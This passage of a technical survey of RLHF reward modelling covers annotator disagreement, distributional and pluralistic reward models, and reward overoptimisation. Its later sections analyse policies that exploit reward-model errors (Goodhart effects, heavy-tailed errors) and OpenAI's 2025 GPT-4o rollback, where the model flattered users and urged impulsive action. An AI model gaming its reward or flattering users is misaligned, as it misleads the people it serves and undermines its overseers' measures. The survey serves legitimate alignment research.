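| Every vote, including conflicting ones | 70.6% / 58.9% | 72.1% / 61.5% |
| One random vote per pair | 71.0% / 60.2% | 72.5% / 60.7% |

Conflicting labels lowered performance on the unanimous pairs by less than one percentage point. Opposite votes on the same pair partly cancel, leaving a net preference for the majority's choice. One random vote per pair worked about as well as all three, so a developer with a fixed budget could label three times as many pairs once each. However, contested pairs did not help much, since the model trained without them did equally well with less data. Nie and colleagues limit their conclusion to engagement, which is subjective,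 and expect that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares soft labels with majority labels for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. After training on MultiPref, soft labels gave lower accuracy on RewardBench (71.7% against 75.9%) but higher accuracy on PPE-P, a benchmark of human choices (59.3% against 57.1%). After training on HelpSteer3, soft labels gave higher accuracy on both, by 1.7 points on RewardBench and 0.6 points on PPE-P.

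Soft labels had a more consistent effect on overconfidence. The Brier score is the average squared error of a predicted probability, so lower is better, and a model that always answered 50% would score 0.25. On PPE-P, using soft labels instead of majority labels lowered the score from 0.295 to 0.236 for models trained on MultiPref and from 0.285 to 0.267 for models trained on HelpSteer3. Three of the four models were so overconfident that always answering 50% would have scored better.

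With a single score per answer, developers still cannot tell why two answers score nearly the same. The scores can be equal when nobody can tell the answers apart, or when each answer has passionate supporters. Developers might ignore the first case but want to handle the second with care.

### Giving each response a spread of scores

A distributional reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two versions in 2023. In both, the spread represents differences between people or contexts, so it would remain even with unlimited data. Ensembles of reward models instead measure the model's own uncertainty.

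The mean-and-variance version gives each response a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It imagines drawing one score for each response and predicts how often A's is higher:

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. The training loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. If the mean is 1 for A and 0 for B, the model predicts that 92% of people will choose A when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2.

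The categorical version divides the scale into a fixed set of values and assigns a probability to each. To predict a choice, it adds up the probabilities of all combinations in which A's value is higher, counting ties as half. Unlike a normal distribution, a categorical distribution can have two peaks, so it can represent an answer that most people mildly dislike and a few love.

A mean-and-variance reward model can help protect a minority only if responses are chosen by something other than the mean. If 80% of people prefer answers that omit the Pell Grant, the model can match that figure only by giving those answers the higher mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead chose responses by the 0.01 quantile, the level that a response's score should exceed 99% of the time, which is μ − 2.33σ for a normal distribution.

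One of their test prompts asks for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful answer a higher mean than the refusal but also a higher variance, because the answer was both helpful and harmful. For example, if the harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the refusal has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, then ranking by a low quantile favors the refusal, which scores 0.3 compared with −1.5 for the harmful answer.

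The researchers tested this on the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels that had misled their single-score model.

| Reward model | Response chosen by | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | Score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance | Low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
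| Categorical | Low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the low quantile roughly halved the failure rate, from 25.1% to 13.4%, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. When responses were chosen by the mean, both distributional models were more vulnerable than the ordinary one, so the improvement came from using the low quantile. The experiment did not train a policy with the reward model. If developers know which criterion each label followed, they can train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine them explicitly. The distributional approach is meant for cases where nobody recorded the criterion.

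The spread in scores can also show that a dataset mixes standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' mean scores. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined.

### Predicting which pairs will divide people

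The 2023 loss did badly when Zhang and colleagues tested it on ordinary disagreements. The mean-and-variance model predicted annotators' choices with only 53.3% accuracy on MultiPref and 57.4% on HelpSteer2, although the same type of model had reached 68.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The loss does not account for ties or distinguish slight preferences from strong ones.

Their own version uses all of this information. It takes the difference between two randomly drawn scores and counts anything within 0.5 of zero as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Training then matches the predicted share of each verdict to the annotators' votes. Someone who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other, so the method also uses the share of ties to estimate how strongly the two judgements are linked.

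They also trained a categorical model on HelpSteer2 to predict how annotators would rate each response from 1 to 5. It flags a response as divisive when ratings of 1 and 5 are both likely. The table gives each model's accuracy and its AUROC for detecting strong disagreement, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy / AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
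| Bradley–Terry, combined verdicts | 66.3% / 0.46 | 68.3% / 0.48 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 loss | 53.3% / 0.55 | 57.4% / 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, new loss | 66.4% / 0.62 | 68.4% / 0.58 |
| Categorical, from ratings | – | 65.9% / 0.65 |

The new mean-and-variance model lost no accuracy, and the categorical one lost about two points. An AUROC of 0.58 to 0.65 is still modest, and a developer who filtered pairs this way would remove many that nobody disputes. The most extreme predictions may be more useful. Zhang and colleagues used the categorical model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and another 8 were underspecified. Developers could remove such cases from training or handle them differently without paying several annotators to label every pair.

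### Why comparisons do not pin down the spread

We can learn little from comparisons about how wide a spread should be. Fang and colleagues prove that the mean-and-variance model's predictions don't change if we add a constant to every mean. The predictions also don't change if we multiply every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, so a standard deviation of 2 has no meaning on its own.

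Those two freedoms do little harm by themselves because they don't change the order of responses, whether we rank them by the mean or by a low quantile. A more practical problem is that a pair's preference rate doesn't determine both the difference in means and the combined spread. A 60% preference for A fits a difference of 0.25 with a spread of 1 as well as it fits a difference of 2.5 with a spread of 10. Comparing the same responses with other responses could help separate these explanations, but most preference datasets use each response only once. Fang and colleagues found that the means and standard deviations learned from comparisons alone were strongly correlated, so the standard deviations added little information.

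The graded verdicts used by Zhang and colleagues help, because fixed limits for ties and slight preferences give the scale a unit. Fang and colleagues instead add two labels to each response, which they call anchors. One records whether the response is above a low quality threshold, and the other whether it is above a high one, which amounts to grading it bad, normal or good. For a threshold τ, the model predicts

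P(above τ) = Φ( (μ − τ) / σ )

Two thresholds give two equations, which are enough to find the mean and standard deviation. For example, if the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of being above −1 and a 50% chance of being above 1, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 2. If the chance of being above −1 is 98% instead, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 1.

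Preference datasets rarely contain such grades, so the team scored each response with an existing reward model or with DeepSeek-V4 as a judge. The table shows accuracy with grades from the smaller DeepSeek model, V4-Flash.

| Reward model (3 billion parameters) | Trained on MultiPref: RewardBench / PPE-P | Trained on HelpSteer3: RewardBench / PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 71.7% / 59.3% | 79.4% / 60.9% |
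| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% / 57.7% | 78.7% / 60.3% |
| Mean and variance, two anchors | 80.4% / 58.2% | 83.8% / 61.4% |

The team also used the reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a small policy, using a stronger reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. The anchored models did best in best-of-n selection, and choosing by a lower quantile improved their results further. Under PPO, quality soon fell with the unanchored mean-and-variance model and with majority labels, but remained stable with the anchored models.

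It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from a better estimate of disagreement. The anchored model was trained on grades from a stronger AI model, and the baselines were not. A fairer comparison would train a single-score model on the same grades. Only one AI judge graded each response, so the grades contain no information about how people differ. The large gains were on RewardBench, where most pairs have a clearly better answer. On PPE-P, the anchored model was 1.1 points worse than Bradley–Terry in one case and 0.5 points better in the other.

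*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a categorical reward model that can also learn from grades of good, normal or bad. Training on these grades raised the model's average accuracy on three benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1.0 points, and lowered its accuracy on RewardBench at all four model sizes. The model already scored responses on a fixed scale of ratings, which may have left less for the grades to add.

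### Separate models for groups and individuals

A spread of scores shows that people disagree about a response, but not how their preferences are related, such as whether the people who dislike long answers also dislike headings. To represent that, developers need several reward models, each of which ranks all the responses.

A mixture of reward models weights each model, usually by the share of people it represents. The models may correspond to known groups, such as age bands, or to clusters of annotators who tend to make the same choices. Personal reward models adjust the score to each user, often by taking a numerical summary of the user's past choices as an extra input.

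Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, point out weaknesses in both group-based and personal reward models. Demographic traits explain only part of the variation in preferences, and people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Small groups may not supply enough data. Personal models often need strong assumptions to learn from a few choices per user, and they risk creating echo chambers.

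Their alternative needs several votes per pair but no information about who cast them. It trains a small set of reward models whose weighted votes should match the annotators' split on every pair. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, models with 70% of the total weight should score A above B. Finding a perfect set is intractable in general, but the authors prove that an average squared error of ε requires only on the order of 1/ε models, however many annotators there are.

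The method trains one model at a time. The first model learns from the soft labels, and each new one learns from the error left by the existing set. After each addition, the method recalculates all the weights. The researchers trained eight models on each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Two to four models were enough to match the annotators' splits better than any single model that always ranks the majority's choice higher, and the gains tapered off at about six.

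That is a low bar, because the measure counts only which answer the single model ranks higher. Scored this way, the model has a squared error of 0.137 (0.37²) on a 63–37 split, while a Bradley–Terry model that predicted a 63% preference would have none. The authors defend their measure by arguing that the order of the scores largely determines what the trained policy does.

The models in the set also may not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose annotators split evenly on both length and formatting. Those who like short answers might also like plain text, or they might like headings and lists. If every pair of answers differs in only one of these features, both cases produce the same split of votes, and only records of who chose what could tell them apart.

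| Design | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| Single score with soft labels | Several votes per pair |
| Mean and variance | Preference pairs, with graded verdicts or quality grades to fix the scale |
| Categorical, from ratings | Several people's ratings of each response |
| Set matched to the annotators' split | Several votes per pair, but no identities |
| Group models | Each annotator's group, or enough choices per annotator to form clusters, and enough pairs in every group |
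| Personal models | Several choices from every user the model is to serve |

### The policy still needs a rule

Keeping people's preferences apart in the reward model only postpones the decision about how to combine them. If the assistant knows who is asking, it can use the matching reward model and mention the grant only to students who need it. Otherwise one policy has to serve everyone. Halpern and colleagues suggest training a policy for each reward model in the set, then showing users several answers, merging the answers into one, or picking a policy with probability proportional to its weight. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers have trained a model's outputs to match the distribution of human values.

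Another option is to protect whichever group does worst. The max-min objective, known from a 2024 method called MaxMin-RLHF, gives each group g its own reward r_g and looks for the policy with the best result for the worst-off group:

maximise, over policies π: ( lowest, over groups g, of the average of r_g(x, y) ) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The result of this rule depends on where each group's scale starts, even though the rule seems a natural remedy for the college assistant. Adding ten to all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group counts as worst off. The table applies several rules, ignoring the KL penalty, to the earlier example, in which mentioning the grant leaves 80% of users 1 unit worse off and the other 20% 10 units better off.

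| Rule | Share of answers that mention the grant |
|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 0% |
| Maximise the average benefit | 100% |
| Sample policies in proportion to their supporters | 20% |
| Max-min, with an answer that omits the grant worth 0 to everyone | 0% |
| Max-min, with each group's preferred answer worth 0 | 91% |
| Max-min, with gains measured from a policy that mentions it half the time | 50% |

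Nobody's preferences change across the last three rows. Choosing by a low quantile has the same weakness when the spread represents different people, because it also compares how badly off they are. Both rules need a common scale across people, which developers have to supply by collecting extra data or by choosing one themselves.

Experiments confirm that the rule for combining ratings affects trained policies. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each response on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways, used DPO to train seven language models on each version, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

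| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| All ratings kept | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and they conclude that majority voting suppresses a useful signal in disagreement. But averaging the ratings did almost as well, even though it also reduces them to a single number per response. The important difference seems to be that one person's strong objection can move an average without changing the majority verdict.

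The amount of data also differed. Keeping all ratings gave about three times as many labels as taking one per response, while raters agreed completely on only about 15% of responses. This may explain why unanimity filtering failed here but did no harm in Meta's experiment, where annotators only had to agree on which of two replies was better. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that raters were represented fairly, since a rule could reduce toxicity further by counting only the ratings of the most easily offended.

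How the ratings were combined mattered more than some differences in who gave them. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's, less than half the difference between keeping all ratings and taking a majority vote. The rating scale had about as much effect as the raters' gender. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the full scale and by 0.198 when the researchers converted the ratings to a yes or no.

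A rule that picks one winner can also make small differences in support look large. In the Malaysian study, Chua and colleagues found that the answer in the first position won on 57 of 107 prompts and the answer in the third on only 14, yet most participants accepted the first on 79 prompts and the third on 73. Ties probably explain part of the gap in wins. Answers in the second position received more approvals overall than those in the first, but won only 36 prompts.

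### When averaging is the better choice

Averaging does the most damage when differences in preference are large and consistent but the prompt doesn't reveal them, as with the students who need financial aid. It can also favour an answer that suits nobody. For example, if half of users want two sentences and half want two pages, a one-page answer may score well with both groups.

For most pairs, though, people's standards overlap. When OpenAI tested reward models on a group of labellers they had not been trained on, accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. Splitting the data by group also increases random error. A group that makes up 20% of annotators supplies a fifth of the comparisons, so its own reward model has about 2.2 times the random error of a pooled one. Developers can reduce this error by sharing most of the model between groups and fitting only a small part separately.

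Max-min lets one group determine the outcome, even if its scores are badly estimated or its members are malicious, whereas a pooled score limits the influence of extreme views. Halpern and colleagues recommend removing reward models that disagree too often with the population as a whole, and they prove that dropping the most extreme models from a well-matched set reduces accuracy by only a limited amount. But how often a model disagrees does not show whether the view it represents is dangerous or just unusual, so developers would still have to decide which minorities to exclude.

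The strongest reason to average is that some disagreement is error, and none of these models can distinguish taste from mistakes using the votes alone. If 20% of annotators click "Zuma" by accident, a set of reward models that matches their votes will give 20% of its weight to the wrong president. Sampling policies in proportion to that weight would produce the wrong answer in one in five conversations, whereas a single score fitted to the same votes would still rank Ramaphosa first.

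## Why does optimising a flawed reward model end up lowering quality?

With any reward model, the optimiser searches for the responses that score highest, which are also the ones whose scores are most likely to be too high. This alone makes quality improve less than the scores suggest, but a policy gets worse only if the reward model has a more specific kind of error.

### Why the winning score is usually too good

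Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If best-of-n selects the highest-scoring of 100 responses, its score averages about 3.5 but its quality only about 1.8, because the top score usually comes partly from high quality and partly from an error in the response's favour.

| Responses sampled | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality of the truly best response |
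|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality and error both average zero, then

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )

The fraction is one half in the table. If the standard deviation of the error doubles, the fraction drops to one fifth, and the best of 100 responses scores 5.6 with a quality of 1.1. The fraction always stays above zero, so a higher score still means higher quality on average. Searching through more responses therefore still improves quality on average, but by less than it raises the score.

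Random labelling errors don't always leave such harmless errors in the reward model. In Wu's experiment, they strengthened its preference for longer responses.

### When the top scorers are worse than the runners-up

For quality to fall, the highest-scoring responses must be worse than those a little further down. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, put this in a formula. Let Q(u) be the average quality of the responses at percentile u of the score, with u running from 0 to 1. Then

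average quality of best-of-n = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du

The factor n × u^(n−1) describes how often the winner comes from each percentile. When n is 64, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1%. Best-of-n can get worse as n grows only if Q decreases somewhere. A flaw near the top matters only when n is large enough for winners to come from there often.

Suppose that quality rises steadily from 0 for the lowest-scoring responses to 1 for the highest, except that the top 1% are worthless.

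| Responses sampled | Quality without the flaw | Quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The reward model's flaw affects one response in a hundred, so a test of average accuracy would barely detect it. Yet picking the response that the reward model scores highest out of 100 gives a worse result than picking one at random.

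A shared bias can make the reward model rank bad responses highest. If it rewards padding, a response can outscore better ones by adding more. The highest-scoring responses can also be unlike any in the training data. Gao and colleagues also use length to illustrate this. If longer answers were always better within the range that annotators saw, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, even though extra length stops helping at some point.

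Length might also correlate with quality without causing it, for instance because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length would then produce longer answers that are no more informative. This wastes part of the search, much as independent error does, but lowers quality only if the extra length does harm.

Errors can do damage even if they don't favour bad responses on average, provided that they are larger for bad responses. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse questions with right and wrong answers whose scores follow two normal distributions. Accuracy first rises with n and then falls if the right answers have the higher mean score but the wrong ones have the larger standard deviation. The mean matters most when n is small. When n is large, the winner comes from the extremes, where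 the more variable group dominates. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right one at roughly

n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher than wrong answers on average, and the right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, their highest score catches up with the right answers' highest score at about 7 samples. With a standard deviation of 1.25, this takes about 3,000 samples. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, best-of-n could do worse than random choice when the reward model's errors grew as quality fell. One reward model that failed in this way still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

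When people genuinely disagree, training can lower average benefit even if every label is correct. In the college assistant example, mentioning the grant was worth 1.2 units to the average user, but labellers preferred the answer without it in most comparisons. A policy that mentioned the grant in half its answers gave an average benefit of 0.60. Training reduced this to 0.24 with β at 1 and to 0.07 with β at 0.5, while the reward model's score rose.

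Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was at least as good as the average. The six exceptions were all in programming. Eurus-RM-7B picked correct responses most often when choosing from two, and 6 percentage points less often when choosing from 32. Three other models got worse as soon as they had a second response to choose from, including NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model, which lost 8 points. However, choosing from 32 responses is mild optimisation, and none of these tasks depended on taste.

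In another of their experiments, the Tulu-3 8B reward model chose among up to 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. When it received the question and answer in the usual format, correctness did not decline significantly as the number of answers grew. When it received only the answer, correctness peaked with four answers to choose from and then fell by 6 points. Hiding the question but keeping the conversation format caused no significant decline, so the unfamiliar format was probably at least part of the cause.

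A bad response can also slow training even if it doesn't get the highest reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training may stall near a bad response if its reward is above the policy's current average but below that of the best response.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy among responses for which the reward model is fairly reliable. Its success depends partly on how common extreme errors are. Errors become rare very quickly as their size increases under a normal distribution, but under a heavy-tailed distribution their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so an occasional error is enormous.

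Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while its true quality stays about the same. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. The table shows two ways for a policy to raise its average score by about 15. Both leave almost all of its responses unchanged and make a few extremely overrated ones more common.

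| | Errors above 1,000 | Errors above 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original share of responses | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion billion |
| New share of responses | 1% | 0.001% |
| Increase in average score | about 15 | about 15 |
| KL divergence | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 11.5 | 18.4 |

The more extreme an error is, the less often the policy has to exploit it to raise the average score, and the lower the KL penalty. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, exploiting them to raise the average score by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112. For comparison, best-of-100 sampling has a KL divergence of 3.6.

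Limiting the Rényi divergence of order 2, shown in the last row, is a possible remedy. It gives more weight than KL divergence to responses whose probability has increased enormously, so it rises where KL divergence falls. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting it also limits the reward increase, for a family of heavy tails somewhat lighter than the one in this example. Best-of-n is less exposed because it can make a response at most n times as likely as before.

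Heavy-tailed errors can still make best-of-n lower quality. Gui and colleagues show that if quality has an upper limit and the error is independent of quality, normally distributed errors let quality approach that limit as n, the number of sampled responses, grows. Errors with an exponential tail make it level off below the limit. With heavy-tailed errors, the winner's quality eventually returns to that of a random response, because an extreme score is almost unrelated to quality. In their simulations, the heaviest tails caused a decline within 512 samples, while for milder ones the decline lay beyond that range.

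Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of Starling 7B on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with high scores, but a policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in reward at a KL divergence of 13. They could not search every sequence, and a light-tailed score doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed. Still, heavy tails don't seem to be the usual explanation for overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the fall OpenAI observed came from errors that depend on quality.

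### The experiment with a gold reward model

That fall is the main result of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's paper, which began the quantitative study of overoptimisation. (The label-noise experiments described earlier were by a different team, Gao, Alon and Metzler.) Measuring a fall in quality directly would require new human judgements at many points during training. The OpenAI team instead used a reward model from InstructGPT with 6 billion parameters. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, and then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold reward.

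The labels always favoured the response with the higher gold reward, so they contained no random errors and no disagreement. The gold reward still rose and then fell, both under best-of-n and under RL with PPO. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

RL: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

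Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

By calculus, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β for best-of-n, where it equals α²/4β, and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for RL, where it equals β × d. The table uses invented constants, with α at 1 for best-of-n and 0.6 for RL, and β at 0.2 for both.

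| KL divergence | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 (peak, n ≈ 1,400) | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.16 (n ≈ 60,000) | 1.17 |
| 25 | out of reach | 1.39 |
| 55 | out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |
| 403 | out of reach | 0 |

The constants reproduce the paper's finding that RL takes far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to make it worse. Some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting either reward. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised.

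Larger proxy reward models did better. Under RL, α was almost the same for all model sizes, and only β shrank as size increased. In the invented example, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 would double the peak gold reward for RL, from 1.5 to 3.0, and the peak would occur much further from the initial policy. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more optimisation before the gold reward starts to fall.

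Training the reward model on more data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons were no better than a single pass, but a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons was substantially better. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but the gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both.

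Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. The penalty otherwise acted like early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings, and Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given KL divergence. If Gao and colleagues' result holds generally, the penalty is a convenient way to stop near the peak gold reward, but raising that peak requires a better reward model.

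Gao and colleagues think α reflects the harmless selection effect. They attribute the fall in gold reward, and hence most of β, to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes might therefore help. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculate that retraining the reward model k times during optimisation would add β × d × log k to the final gold reward, but they did not test this.

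Results for a single prompt can be much more erratic than the averages. When the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response that a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge". The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy reward but a much lower gold reward. The highest-scoring of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in, and the gold model rated this above the sponge. Because the gold reward also comes from a model, the experiment can't show what happens when the policy exploits an error that the gold model shares with people.

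Lambert describes a test in which Anthropic split its human-labelled comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. Both models learned from the same pool of annotators, so the test can detect errors specific to one half of the data but not biases that the annotators share. Lambert adds that DPO is also prone to overoptimisation.

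### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues could not find a neat formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

They derive it from a simple model with a large stock of possible responses. The quality of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each prompt makes a random share p of them relevant. The initial policy chooses without regard to quality. They prove that no policy can then gain more than

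s × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The proof has one part for each of the two quantities in the minimum. A policy that chooses without regard to quality produces responses of average quality. Moving the policy by a KL divergence of K can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most s × √(2K), however much the developer knows about the responses.

For the other part, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels contain no information about the quality of any other response. So at best the policy picks the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of that many normal draws exceeds the average by at most s × √(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

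To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues take √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, which ranks them all. The policy then chooses the highest-ranked relevant response, or the best of a random subset if the KL budget is tight. When both budgets are large, this policy comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit. If the labels are noisy but follow the Bradley–Terry model, ranking responses by their share of wins works almost as well, because each response is compared many times and the errors average out.

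The formula implies steeply diminishing returns from more data. If every response is relevant to the prompt, the limit is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by 37%. The corresponding KL budgets are about 7 and 13. RL needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a developer could not simply apply these numbers to PPO.

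The formula alone explains why gains stop but not why quality falls. A policy that reaches the limit can stay there however large K becomes. In the proof, the proxy scores each response at its expected quality given the comparisons, so a policy's expected proxy reward always equals its expected quality. A response that appears in no comparison gets an average score, and the optimiser gains nothing by choosing it. Real reward models extrapolate and can give such a response a very high score on little evidence. Scarce data becomes harmful when the reward model's scores don't reflect how little evidence supports them. Ensembles of reward models are meant to address this weakness.

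The experiments followed the gold-reward design on a larger scale. NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward supplied the labels, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, sampled 600 responses to each from a small Qwen model, and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward across all values of n.

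They then fitted four curves to the ten peaks for each type of proxy. The table shows each curve's R², where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Proxy | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

With clean labels, the predicted curve also fitted well for the proxies with 1.7 billion parameters (0.989) and 4 billion parameters (0.972). Results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n by reweighting the sampled responses to approximate the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

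The noisy labels came from drawing each choice from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. Most of these errors were on closely matched pairs, as human errors probably are. The curve still fitted, but less closely, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963 across both methods. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted these noisy results slightly better than its square root. The high R² shows that the curve kept its shape, but the noise could still have lowered the whole curve. The theory allows for this, because the gain it guarantees with noisy labels depends on the amount of noise.

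The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, since each fit uses ten points. The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, so the effect of more comparisons can't be separated from the effect of more varied ones. They found the best n by looking at the gold reward, which a developer wouldn't have.

Two larger gaps remain. No person labelled any data, and the noise included no shared bias or conflicting tastes. The researchers also never trained a policy, because both methods only select or reweight responses from a fixed model. RL can produce responses that this model would almost never give, and a proxy is least reliable on those responses.

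### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too much. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a change in reward signals can go wrong in a product.

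OpenAI trains ChatGPT updates with RL on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

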